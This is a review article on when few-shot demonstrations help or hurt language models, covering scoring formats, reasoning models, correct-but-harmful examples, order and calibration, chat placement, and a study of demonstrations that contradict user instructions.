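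Pushkin and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. A strict rule accepted only a number after four hash signs. The more lenient method asked the model, once it had replied, to state just its final number. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Demonstrations | Strict rule | Model restates its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
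| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The other column shows that the model could already solve most of the problems, so the gains in the strict column came from learning where to put the answer rather than from learning mathematics. An instruction could also teach this. When Pushkin and colleagues added a description of the answer format, the model scored 83.3% under the strict rule with only one demonstration.

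*When Demonstrations Fail*, the study of audio-language models, likewise found that one demonstration raised the share of replies in the required format from about 60% to 98% but barely changed skill at the task. Better formatting is still useful if a program has to read the replies, since the program cannot use a correct answer that it fails to find. But a single accuracy score does not distinguish better formatting from greater skill.

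A mismatch between prompt and scorer had also distorted comparisons of few-shot and zero-shot prompts. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common testing programs took the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. But the prompts told the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box, which need not contain the last number. Few-shot prompts did better than zero-shot ones with the original scorer, but the zero-shot prompt did better when the scorer read the box.

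Cheng and colleagues then replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" while keeping the original scorer. The more they replaced, the lower the scores fell. Yet even demonstrations reduced to the closing phrase "So the answer is" and the answer were better than none. Replacing that phrase as well brought accuracy back to the zero-shot level, so the ending accounted for much of the demonstrations' benefit.

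### Worked solutions for models that already reason

With the scorer corrected, Cheng and colleagues tested whether demonstrations still helped on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. They tried seven ways to pick eight demonstrations, including random choice and methods that favour similar, varied or complex problems. For most of the recent models, including the larger Qwen2.5 ones, the zero-shot prompt did as well or better. When they varied the number of demonstrations, they found only a few improvements on GSM8K, of around 0.2 points, and nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than zero-shot on MATH.

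Worked solutions still clearly improved older and weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, the original Qwen-7B and the small Llama-3.2-1B, perhaps because these models could not reliably produce the intermediate steps on their own. This fits the missing-information explanation if "information" includes a method the model lacks.

Cheng and colleagues argue that stronger models largely ignore the demonstrations. When they replaced half of the tokens in the demonstrations' worked solutions with "XXX", accuracy hardly changed in most settings. But Pushkin and colleagues found that demonstrations can greatly lower a model's score, which could not happen if the model ignored them completely. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% of the GSM8K problems when given only the problem, and 86.1% when "Let's think step by step" was added. With worked solutions from the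 dataset, its best score was 74.2%.

Pushkin and colleagues explain the loss as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A worked solution encourages the model to reason in steps, but it also pushes the model towards someone else's style and format. Mathstral already reasons in steps, so the demonstrations mainly distract it. To test this, the researchers replaced the dataset's solutions with correct ones that Mathstral had written itself. With eight of these, it scored 83.3%, almost as high as with no demonstrations. So most of the loss came from how the dataset's solutions were written, rather than from including examples at all.

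Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, did need some guidance, but a short instruction was enough. It scored 67.3% with the problem alone, up to 80.3% with solutions from the dataset as demonstrations, and 81.4% with the sentence "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations. The study dates from August 2026, but its three models are from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence for the trend in its title.

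None of these models is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models: three from the Qwen3 family and two trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. For each test question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 to the prompt, with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. Two of the models had been trained on this kind of reasoning, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain their results.

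Adding demonstrations lowered every model's accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. The reasoning traces in these demonstrations are long, so prompt length may account for part of the loss.

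Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to copying from problems that look similar. In one case, the target problem was about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to around 18. The model copied this step and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

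The conclusion that Wang and colleagues treat as a mistake is true if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and divisibility by 11 requires that difference to be a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different nonzero digits add up to at least 10, so the difference must be 0. The model therefore reached a correct intermediate result without deriving it, which is evidence that it copied but not that copying did any harm.

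The example about a row of chairs is more convincing. The target problem prohibited choosing three consecutive chairs but allowed two. The demonstration prohibited choosing two adjacent chairs, and the model applied that stricter rule to the target problem.

If copying is the problem, hiding the demonstration before the model writes its answer should help. When Wang and colleagues did this, after letting the model reason with the demonstration in view, they recovered part of the loss. They also developed a longer procedure, in which the model compares the demonstration problem with the target problem, writes down which techniques carry over, and solves the target without seeing the worked solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME 2025 with this procedure, up from 34.0% with no demonstrations. The worked solutions therefore contained something useful, but reading them directly hurt the models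 more than it helped.

### Classification

Demonstrations still help a strong model sort texts into categories. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared prompts with four demonstrations to prompts with none on five classification tasks. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories, counting rare and common ones equally.

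| Task | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 87.9 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Type of question | 92.6 | 93.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 85.9 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 75.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.2 gained about 1 point or less on each task. When the prompt also asked it to think step by step, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.2 points and were largest for irony and sarcasm. A gain of less than a point could easily depend on which four examples the prompt contained, but GPT-5.2 improved in all ten comparisons.

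The difference between maths and sarcasm fits the missing-information explanation. Unlike the answer to a sum, the line between sarcastic and sincere depends on who is judging. In the sarcasm dataset, the people who wrote the tweets also labelled them. With no demonstrations, Qwen3-8B agreed with those labels only 32% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would have given about 50%, so the model was consistently drawing the line in a different place. Four demonstrations raised agreement only to 44%.

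On the question-type task, the four examples lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model relied too heavily on them. The task has six categories, so at least two had no example. The base models in *In-Context Fixation* almost never used a label that was missing from the demonstrations. A weaker form of this effect could explain part of the drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B gained 10 points from demonstrations on the same task when it reasoned step by step.

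### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct examples can hurt a model's performance. They used prompts of 32 labelled film reviews, editing some reviews to change their sentiment and updating the labels to match. For instance, one review labelled "positive" began "I can say" and called a film wonderful. The edited version began "I can't say" and was labelled "negative".

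The percentages in the table are the share of the 32 demonstration reviews that Qiu and colleagues edited. Every demonstration is correct, whether edited or not. The test reviews are always the originals, and the column "none" shows accuracy without demonstrations.

| Model | None | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% |
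| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Qiu and colleagues separate whether a demonstration is correct from whether it is useful. They define the usefulness of demonstration $i$ as the error it prevents:

$$U_i = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

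Here $R(D)$ is the expected error rate on the test inputs when the prompt contains the demonstrations $D$, and $D \setminus i$ is $D$ without demonstration $i$. A negative $U_i$ means the model would do better without demonstration $i$. Whether a demonstration is correct depends only on the demonstration itself, but $U_i$ also depends on the other demonstrations and the test inputs.

An edited review keeps most of its original words but has the opposite label. For a model that gives more weight to "wonderful" than to "can't", the prompt would therefore resemble one with flipped labels. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learns the reversal as part of the rule and applies it to ordinary reviews.

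In a control experiment that replaced all 32 reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%. Losing the useful examples therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

Most models did better on edited test reviews when the demonstrations were edited too. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with no demonstrations, 46.1% with original ones and 93.9% with edited ones. Two of the smallest models were exceptions, including Qwen3.5-2B, which fell from 39.2% to 15.8%. For most models, then, demonstrations work better when they resemble the inputs the model will receive.

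This is consistent with the finding that similar problems mislead reasoning models, because those problems shared their wording but needed different solutions. In both studies, the harm came from a demonstration that looked like the test input but led to a different answer.

Edited demonstrations can still be better than none when the task is harder. Qiu and colleagues gave models logic problems with eight worked solutions. In some prompts, they added distracting facts to the problems and shuffled their premises. On the hardest set, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% with no demonstrations, 74.5% with clean ones and 67.6% when all eight had distractions.

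### One wrong demonstration among several

Random labels did little damage in Min and colleagues' tests, where the models had already learned what "positive" meant. Wrong demonstrations do more damage when the demonstrations are the only source of the rule. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) made one demonstration follow a wrong rule and left the rest correct. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for, and another was to learn invented words for familiar things.

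Across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this single error lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. When the error changed Qwen3-4B's answer in the arithmetic task from right to wrong, the new answer followed the bad demonstration's rule 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues probed the network's layers to look for the cause. They found traces of both rules in the early and middle layers, but a preference appeared only in the late layers. In a typical reading near the end, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. Without the bad demonstration, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.00.

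They also found that some attention heads in the earlier layers gave too much weight to demonstrations in certain positions, while some in the later layers shifted support towards the wrong rule. Switching off a few of these heads improved accuracy by more than 10%. Developers who write demonstrations to explain an unfamiliar rule therefore gain more from checking each one than from adding another.

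### Order and calibration

The early evidence on the order of demonstrations came from GPT-3-generation models. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) showed that the same few demonstrations could give close to the best known accuracy in one order and little better than guessing in another. It is possible to try all 24 orders of four demonstrations, but eight demonstrations have 40,320 orders.

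*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) traced part of the problem to a bias in the labels. GPT-3 tended to favour labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. The proposed remedy, called calibration, measures this bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and then corrects for it. The model's answer becomes the label with the highest ratio:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

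Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ for the real input $x$, and $p(y \mid \text{N/A})$ is its probability when the input is "N/A", with the same demonstrations in both prompts. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 when the review is "N/A", and 0.7 and 0.3 for a real review. The uncorrected answer is "positive", even though the real review makes that label less likely than "N/A" does. Dividing each label's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.875 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", so the calibrated answer is "negative".

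Calibration requires access to the label probabilities. It also corrects only a constant bias towards one label, so it would not undo a wrong rule that the model learned from a bad demonstration.

Later results do not support a simple rule about which end of the list matters most. Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 film reviews and varied the position of the four originals. Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited reviews came last, next to the test review, and 70.1% when they came first. They conclude that smaller models give more weight to recent examples. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% when the edited reviews came last and 85.2% when they came first. The two models' prompts also differed, since only Llama-3.1-8B's had a chat template. Llama-3.1-70B scored almost 100% in every arrangement, but the task was too easy for that model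 to reveal much about order.

### How well does missing information explain the results?

O'Brien and colleagues also ran their altered arithmetic task with the rule stated in words, which directly tests whether demonstrations help by supplying missing information. If so, demonstrations should help much less when the prompt already states the rule.

| Model | No rule, no demonstrations | No rule, 512 | Rule stated, no demonstrations | Rule stated, 512 |
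|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4% | 16.9% | 43.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B gained 31.3 points from 512 demonstrations when it was not given the rule, but only 0.1 points when it was. Giving GPT-5 the rule reduced its gain from 67.4 points to 12.7. The remaining gain may come from information that the written rule leaves out. For example, "The digits 2 and 8 were exchanged" leaves unclear whether the exchange also applies to the result.

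The prediction holds well here, but supplying the information in demonstrations is not always enough. Qwen2.5-1.5B could use the rule when the prompt stated it but could not extract it from 512 demonstrations. GPT-5 was the only model in the study that did better with 512 demonstrations and no rule than with the rule and no demonstrations. A developer who can state the rule should therefore do so before collecting demonstrations.

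The explanation is weaker at accounting for cases where demonstrations hurt performance. It implies that they should make no difference when the instruction is complete, but Mathstral lost about 10 points and some reasoning models lost far more. A demonstration also conveys things its author did not mean to teach, such as a terse style, a step that suits only one problem, or an apparent link between "wonderful" and "negative". It helps when the useful information outweighs these unintended lessons.

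The fruit-grid puzzles are harder to explain by missing information, because the final puzzle already contained the walk and the example moves. Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations helped even when they came from grids with a different layout. Demonstrations from separate instances of a task also improved results on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello. The demonstrations may have shown the models how to use information that was already in the prompt. Calling that "missing information" would make the term so broad that no result could count against the explanation.

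## Where in the chat should demonstrations go?

Demonstrations can go in the system message or the user message, and before or after the question. They can also be plain text inside one message or a series of prewritten turns. Researchers have measured the effect of position on many models, but few have compared demonstrations written as plain text with those written as turns.

### One block in four positions

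Cobbina and Zhou gave ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same five demonstrations in four positions:

| Position | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Start of system | demonstrations, instructions | question |
| End of system | instructions, demonstrations | question |
| Start of user (the default) | instructions | demonstrations, question |
| End of user | instructions | question, demonstrations |

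Accuracy change is the difference in accuracy between a prompt with demonstrations in a given position and a prompt with none. Prediction change is the share of answers that differ from those the model gives when the demonstrations are in the default position.

Suppose a model sorts ten support emails. It gets five right with no demonstrations, eight with demonstrations in the default position, and seven with demonstrations at the end of the user message. Compared with no demonstrations, accuracy rises 30 points with the default position and 20 points with the end position. Moving the demonstrations from the default position to the end makes two right answers wrong, makes one wrong answer right, and changes the other wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Four of the ten answers have changed, so the prediction change is 40%. In the paper's tables for multiple-choice tasks, however, the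 share of changed answers always equals the share that became right plus the share that became wrong, so the prediction change calculated that way would apparently be only 30% here.

### Results by task

These averages over the ten models come from the paper's raw scores. The paper scores the first four tasks by accuracy and SQuAD, where models answer questions from a passage, by exact match. It scores GSM8K by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the two summarization tasks by ROUGE-L.

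| Task | Start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
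| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

On most tasks, demonstrations worked worst when placed after the question. Results for the three earlier positions differed much less from each other. On MMLU, those three did not differ significantly, but each was significantly better than the last position. The MNLI results are uninformative because the models scored about 33% at every position, the same as random guessing among three answers.

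Cobbina and Zhou conclude that demonstrations work best at the start of the prompt, but the averages give little support for this. Putting demonstrations at the start of the system message was never clearly better than putting them at the end of it, and it was 5.5 points worse on GSM8K.

Role also had little effect on average. Moving the block from the end of the system message to the start of the user message, which changes little besides its role, shifted the average by at most 1.3 points on any task.

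### Model size and exceptions

Larger models were often, but not always, less sensitive to where the demonstrations were placed. On MMLU, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user message to its end lowered the score of Llama-3-3B by 34 points, Llama-3-8B by 1 point and Llama-3-70B by 4 points. Qwen-1.5B lost 12 points and Qwen-7B lost 28, while Qwen-72B gained 1. Mixtral 8x7B lost 44 points despite being larger than most of the other models.

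The worst case was Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model, which fell from 93% to 5%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. Its prompt ended with five solved questions, and it may have responded to those instead of answering the question before them. The scoring program also marked wrong any reply it could not match to an option. The 5% score is therefore poor evidence that the model had lost the knowledge it needed.

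Some models did better with demonstrations at the end of the user message than at the start. Llama-3-70B's GSM8K score rose from 12.1 to 41.9, and Mixtral's from 27.7 to 35.8. But these scores measure word overlap, and the paper gives no exact-match results for GSM8K. A reply containing only the correct number would score close to zero because it would share almost no words with a worked solution. Llama-3-70B may therefore have become better at arithmetic, or it may just have started writing out its working.

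Position also had a different effect when models summarized book chapters, where prompts with five demonstrations were about 23,000 tokens long. The two largest of the six models tested wrote their best summaries with the demonstrations last. Qwen-72B's ROUGE-L score rose from 9.9 in the default position to 16.9, and Llama-3-70B's rose from 9.1 to 13.4.

### How large is the effect?

The paper gives three figures for its largest effect: gains of up to 6 points in the abstract, and swings of up to 20 points and, later, up to 50 in the introduction. The 20-point figure matches the result for Qwen-1.5B on AG News, where it scored 76% with demonstrations at the start of the system message and 56% with them at the end of the user message. The Cohere model's drop on MMLU is much larger than 50 points. No table clearly corresponds to the 6-point figure, and some gains from moving demonstrations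 to the start are larger, such as Mistral-7B's 8-point gain on SQuAD.

The gain over using no demonstrations is less clear. For MMLU, the paper's significance test uses an average zero-shot accuracy of 33.6%, which implies that demonstrations placed before the question added about 35 points. But elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 18 points from the best position.

The tables of changed answers suggest a much smaller gain from demonstrations. According to the captions, the baseline is the default position, but the tables also list changed answers for that position, so the baseline must be something else, probably the zero-shot prompt. Working back from the raw scores gives an average baseline of nearly 70% on MMLU, about the same as with demonstrations. For Qwen-1.5B on AG News, the baseline comes out at about 76%, so demonstrations did not help in any position. The comparison between positions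 is more reliable because it uses only the raw scores.

Small differences are still uncertain. The tables appear to use 200 questions per task, so a 2-point difference for one model is four answers.

### Position or order?

When demonstrations go at the end of the user message, the model reads the question before any examples, and the last text before its reply is a solved example instead of the question. This layout also adds the words "Answer this question". The experiment cannot show which of these changes lowers accuracy. One test would be to repeat the question after the demonstrations. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be the lack of a question just before the reply.

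Placing demonstrations at the start of the system message has a similar problem, because it moves them both earlier in the prompt and ahead of the instructions. None of the four layouts uses prewritten turns, so the study doesn't show whether demonstrations work better as text or as part of a conversation.

### Text or turns?

In an early comparison, *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT models imitate characters from film and television scripts. It selected the five most relevant exchanges from a character's dialogue and presented each as a user message and an assistant reply. GPT evaluators preferred the resulting imitations to those produced with ordinary few-shot text. *RoleLLM* argues that chat training had made these models better at using a conversation's history and worse at learning from examples in plain text. But the test measured how well models imitated a way of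 speaking, which is natural to demonstrate in a conversation.

LangChain, which makes software for building programs around language models, tested both formats on a task closer to ordinary software in *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024). Models had to do arithmetic with altered tools, such as an addition tool that always added an extra 1.2. Claude 3 Haiku scored 11% with no examples and 75% with three examples as messages. The Claude 3 models gained little or nothing when the examples were a single string in the system message, and OpenAI's models gained little from examples in general.

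The two formats also differed in placement, with the string inside the system message and the message version after it. The string used ChatML, a format for role markers that OpenAI introduced, and LangChain notes that this may have put the Claude models at a disadvantage. A fairer test would have put the string in the user message and used neutral labels.

Li and Ni (2026) compare the two placements more directly in *Measured or Real?*. They gave four small instruction-tuned models science questions from ARC-Easy, with the same two solved examples either written into the prompt before the question or split into earlier turns. Each assistant turn contained only the letter of the right answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over four wordings of the instruction.

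| Model | No examples | Two examples as text | Two examples as turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.5% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Compared with giving no examples, giving examples as text lowered the scores of three of the four models, while giving the same examples as turns raised them. The wording of the instruction also mattered less with turns. With examples as text, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 75% and 78% with three of the four wordings but 36.6% with the other. With turns, it scored between 89.3% and 89.5% with all four.

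The scoring program chose the answer letter with the highest next-token probability, so a wordy reply could not lower the score. Presenting the examples as chat turns may still have helped by showing a letter directly after the assistant marker, where the model had to produce its own. That would not explain why presenting them as text lowered the score so much, since Llama-3.2-3B had answered well without any examples.

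This is good evidence that the choice can matter, but it covers only one task and four models of at most 3 billion parameters. It gives no reason to expect a 20-point difference in a large model from 2026. A comparison on current large models, with the same examples in the same order, would be much more useful to developers.

### The setting in evaluation software

The choice between text and turns can also change which model appears better. In the main part of their study, Li and Ni compared 15 models on four benchmarks, always writing the examples as text. In 16 pairs, one model was ahead with no examples and the other was ahead with two examples. Llama-3.2-3B was in 15 of those pairs. On ARC-Easy, it led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed by 16.6 points with them. Since writing the examples as turns removed Llama's drop on this benchmark, the reversal probably had more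 to do with the examples' format than with the models' ability to learn from them.

Version 0.4.3 of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness added chat templates and an option, `fewshot_as_multiturn`, that controls whether each demonstration becomes a separate exchange. The release notes (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) also list a change that records this setting in the results files. The option remains in version 0.5.

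NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* turns the option on in an example that tests Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with eight demonstrations. The harness's guide and release notes explain how to use the setting but don't compare scores with it on and off. Anyone comparing two published few-shot scores should therefore check this setting as well as the number of demonstrations.

### What each format implies

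A prewritten assistant turn shows the model exactly what its reply should look like, including where it starts and stops. If a company wants the reply to be the single word "billing", an assistant message containing only that word shows this more precisely than a label inside a longer text.

The drawback of writing demonstrations as chat turns is that they look like real history. If a demonstration contains an email about a double charge, the model may treat it as an earlier complaint from the same customer. In one of LangChain's examples, the assistant ignored a tool's result, the user corrected it, and the assistant then gave the right answer. Written as turns, this looks like an error the model has just made in the current conversation.

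Earlier turns can also lower the quality of open-ended replies. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, gave models self-contained requests both alone and at the end of a conversation on a related topic, with earlier assistant replies written by GPT-4. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's two replies against each other, so a score of 50% for the reply in the conversation would mean no overall difference. Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5.2 at 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat at 40.2%. These earlier turns were not chosen to demonstrate the task, so well-chosen examples might still help more than the extra turns hurt.

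Putting the demonstrations in a single user message avoids presenting them as earlier turns that never happened, especially if a heading labels them as examples and the real question comes after them. But the model then has to infer how an answer inside a user message corresponds to its own reply.

LangChain's *How to use few-shot prompting with tool calling* describes a compromise that keeps the examples as turns but names the speakers "example_user" and "example_assistant". The system message tells the model to treat past tool use as an example. This works only if the names reach the model. A chat template with no place for names could drop them, just as Gemma-3's template dropped tool messages, so a developer should check the final token sequence.

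## Which wins when demonstrations contradict an instruction?

If prewritten assistant turns break an instruction the user gave at the start, the model can follow the instruction or the pattern, but not both. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set up this conflict in 13 models and found that the models usually switched to the pattern quickly. When the instruction asked for a fixed phrase, the median model followed it no more than half the time after two contradicting turns. When it asked for a full task, such as a translation, the median model took six turns to drop to that level.

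### One trial, turn by turn

In a trial with two contradicting turns, the system message is "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message contains an instruction to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The next message, in the assistant role, is "EU". The user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the assistant message is again "EU". The user then asks for the capital of Ireland, and this time the model writes the reply. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

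A figure caption in the paper calls the instruction a system instruction, but it is in the first user message. The results therefore don't show how reliably models would follow a system message that demonstrations contradict.

Camassa and Shiller tested conversations of 12 lengths, from 1 to 50 contradicting turns, with 35 sets of questions at each length. Five instructions asked for a fixed phrase, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight asked for a full task, such as translating each question into Russian after earlier turns had translated into French, or writing JavaScript after earlier turns had used Python. When the instruction asked for a fixed phrase, the reply had to match it exactly, apart from spaces and punctuation, so a longer reply containing "USA" did not count as compliance.

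### Results by model

The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and the number of contradicting turns at which its rate first fell to 50% or lower. None of the models used a reasoning mode.

| Model | Fixed phrase, average | Turns to half | Full task, average | Turns to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
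| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
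| Mean | 27% | | 43% | |

Half of the 12 conversation lengths are eight turns or fewer, so the averages mostly describe short conversations. Most of these rates would be lower if the lengths were spread evenly between 1 and 50 turns.

Llama 3.3 is the clearest exception. After 50 contradicting turns, it still gave the instructed phrase 95% of the time, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why. The two Llama models are the only ones that did worse on full tasks than on fixed phrases.

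GPT-5.2's compliance on full tasks took the longest to fall to half, but this overstates its robustness. Its compliance averaged 57% overall, so it must have averaged less than 70% before 43 turns. It complied somewhat more than half the time for most of the range, while Llama 3.3 started at 100% and fell more steeply.

More capable models did not reliably comply more. Neither GPQA scores nor scores on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, significantly predicted compliance, although IFBench came close on full tasks (r = 0.55, p = 0.052). With 13 models, the study could detect only a strong relationship.

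The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places, and the figures here come from the tables. According to the text, nearly all models comply at high rates after one contradicting turn, and six remain above half after three. For fixed phrases, the table shows four models at half or below after one turn and only four above half after three. GPT-5.2's compliance rate on fixed phrases is 10% in the main table but 17% in a later comparison with its reasoning mode.

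### Why full tasks hold up better

With full tasks, unlike fixed phrases, the model has to use the question, and its replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested these two differences separately on three models, using two more kinds of instruction. One asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", after earlier turns in which every answer was "economics". This requires reading the question, but the reply is a single word. The other asked for one to three sentences about a random subject, whatever the question was, so the replies vary but don't depend on the question.

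| Instruction | Pattern in earlier turns | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" | "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| "science" or "humanities" | "economics" | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about animals | Sentences about geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Sentences about geography | Sentences about animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of the eight full tasks | varies | 38% | 57% | 70% |

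For Gemma and GPT-5.2, having to read the question helped only a little. Writing varied sentences helped at least as much as a full task, even though the model could ignore the question. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output is the main source of robustness. They suggest this is because induction heads can easily copy one repeated word but have less to copy from varied sentences, though they did not examine the models' internals.

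This conclusion rests on two models. Llama 3.3 did much worse with varied sentences than with single words. The paper describes it as near its ceiling in both follow-ups, but its scores of 51% and 73% are well below that. The varied replies were also longer, so length could explain some of the difference. Repeating one long passage word for word in every earlier turn would help separate the effect of length from that of variety.

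If variety does matter, tasks with one-word answers are the most vulnerable to contradictory demonstrations. In the support-email example, a few wrong labels early in a conversation could affect later labels more than a few badly written letters would affect later letters.

### The pull of trained values

Models were more likely to follow an instruction that agreed with what they had learned in training. When the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the pattern was "I hate being helpful", they complied 32% of the time on average, compared with 18% when the phrases were swapped. They complied 33% of the time when the instruction was to say "The earth is round" and the pattern was "The earth is flat", and 23% when those were swapped.

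Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap. Over both pairs of phrases, it followed the helpful or true instruction 87% of the time and the unhelpful or false one 6% of the time. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Gemma-3-27B. Opus's average of 49% over all five fixed phrases implies that it followed the neutral "USA" instruction about 60% of the time, so unhelpful or false phrases lowered its compliance more than helpful or true ones raised it.

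Swapping the phrases changes the pattern as well as the instruction. When Opus ignored an instruction to say "I hate being helpful", the pattern contained a phrase Opus was already inclined to say. The 81-point gap combines reluctance to say one phrase with readiness to say the other. Measuring either alone would require a neutral pattern.

The effect was also inconsistent on full tasks, where models had to work a liking or dislike of being helpful into longer answers. GPT-5.2 complied 48 points more often when told to express a liking than a dislike, but Kimi K2 complied 51 points less often. The average gap was only 4 points.

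### Reasoning and training

Letting a model reason before it answered made a large difference in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested both ways.

| Model | Fixed phrase, no reasoning | Fixed phrase, reasoning | Full task, no reasoning | Full task, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.2's average compliance stayed above half at every length tested, for both fixed phrases and full tasks. Hermes-4's fell to half after 31 turns on fixed phrases and 22 on full tasks.

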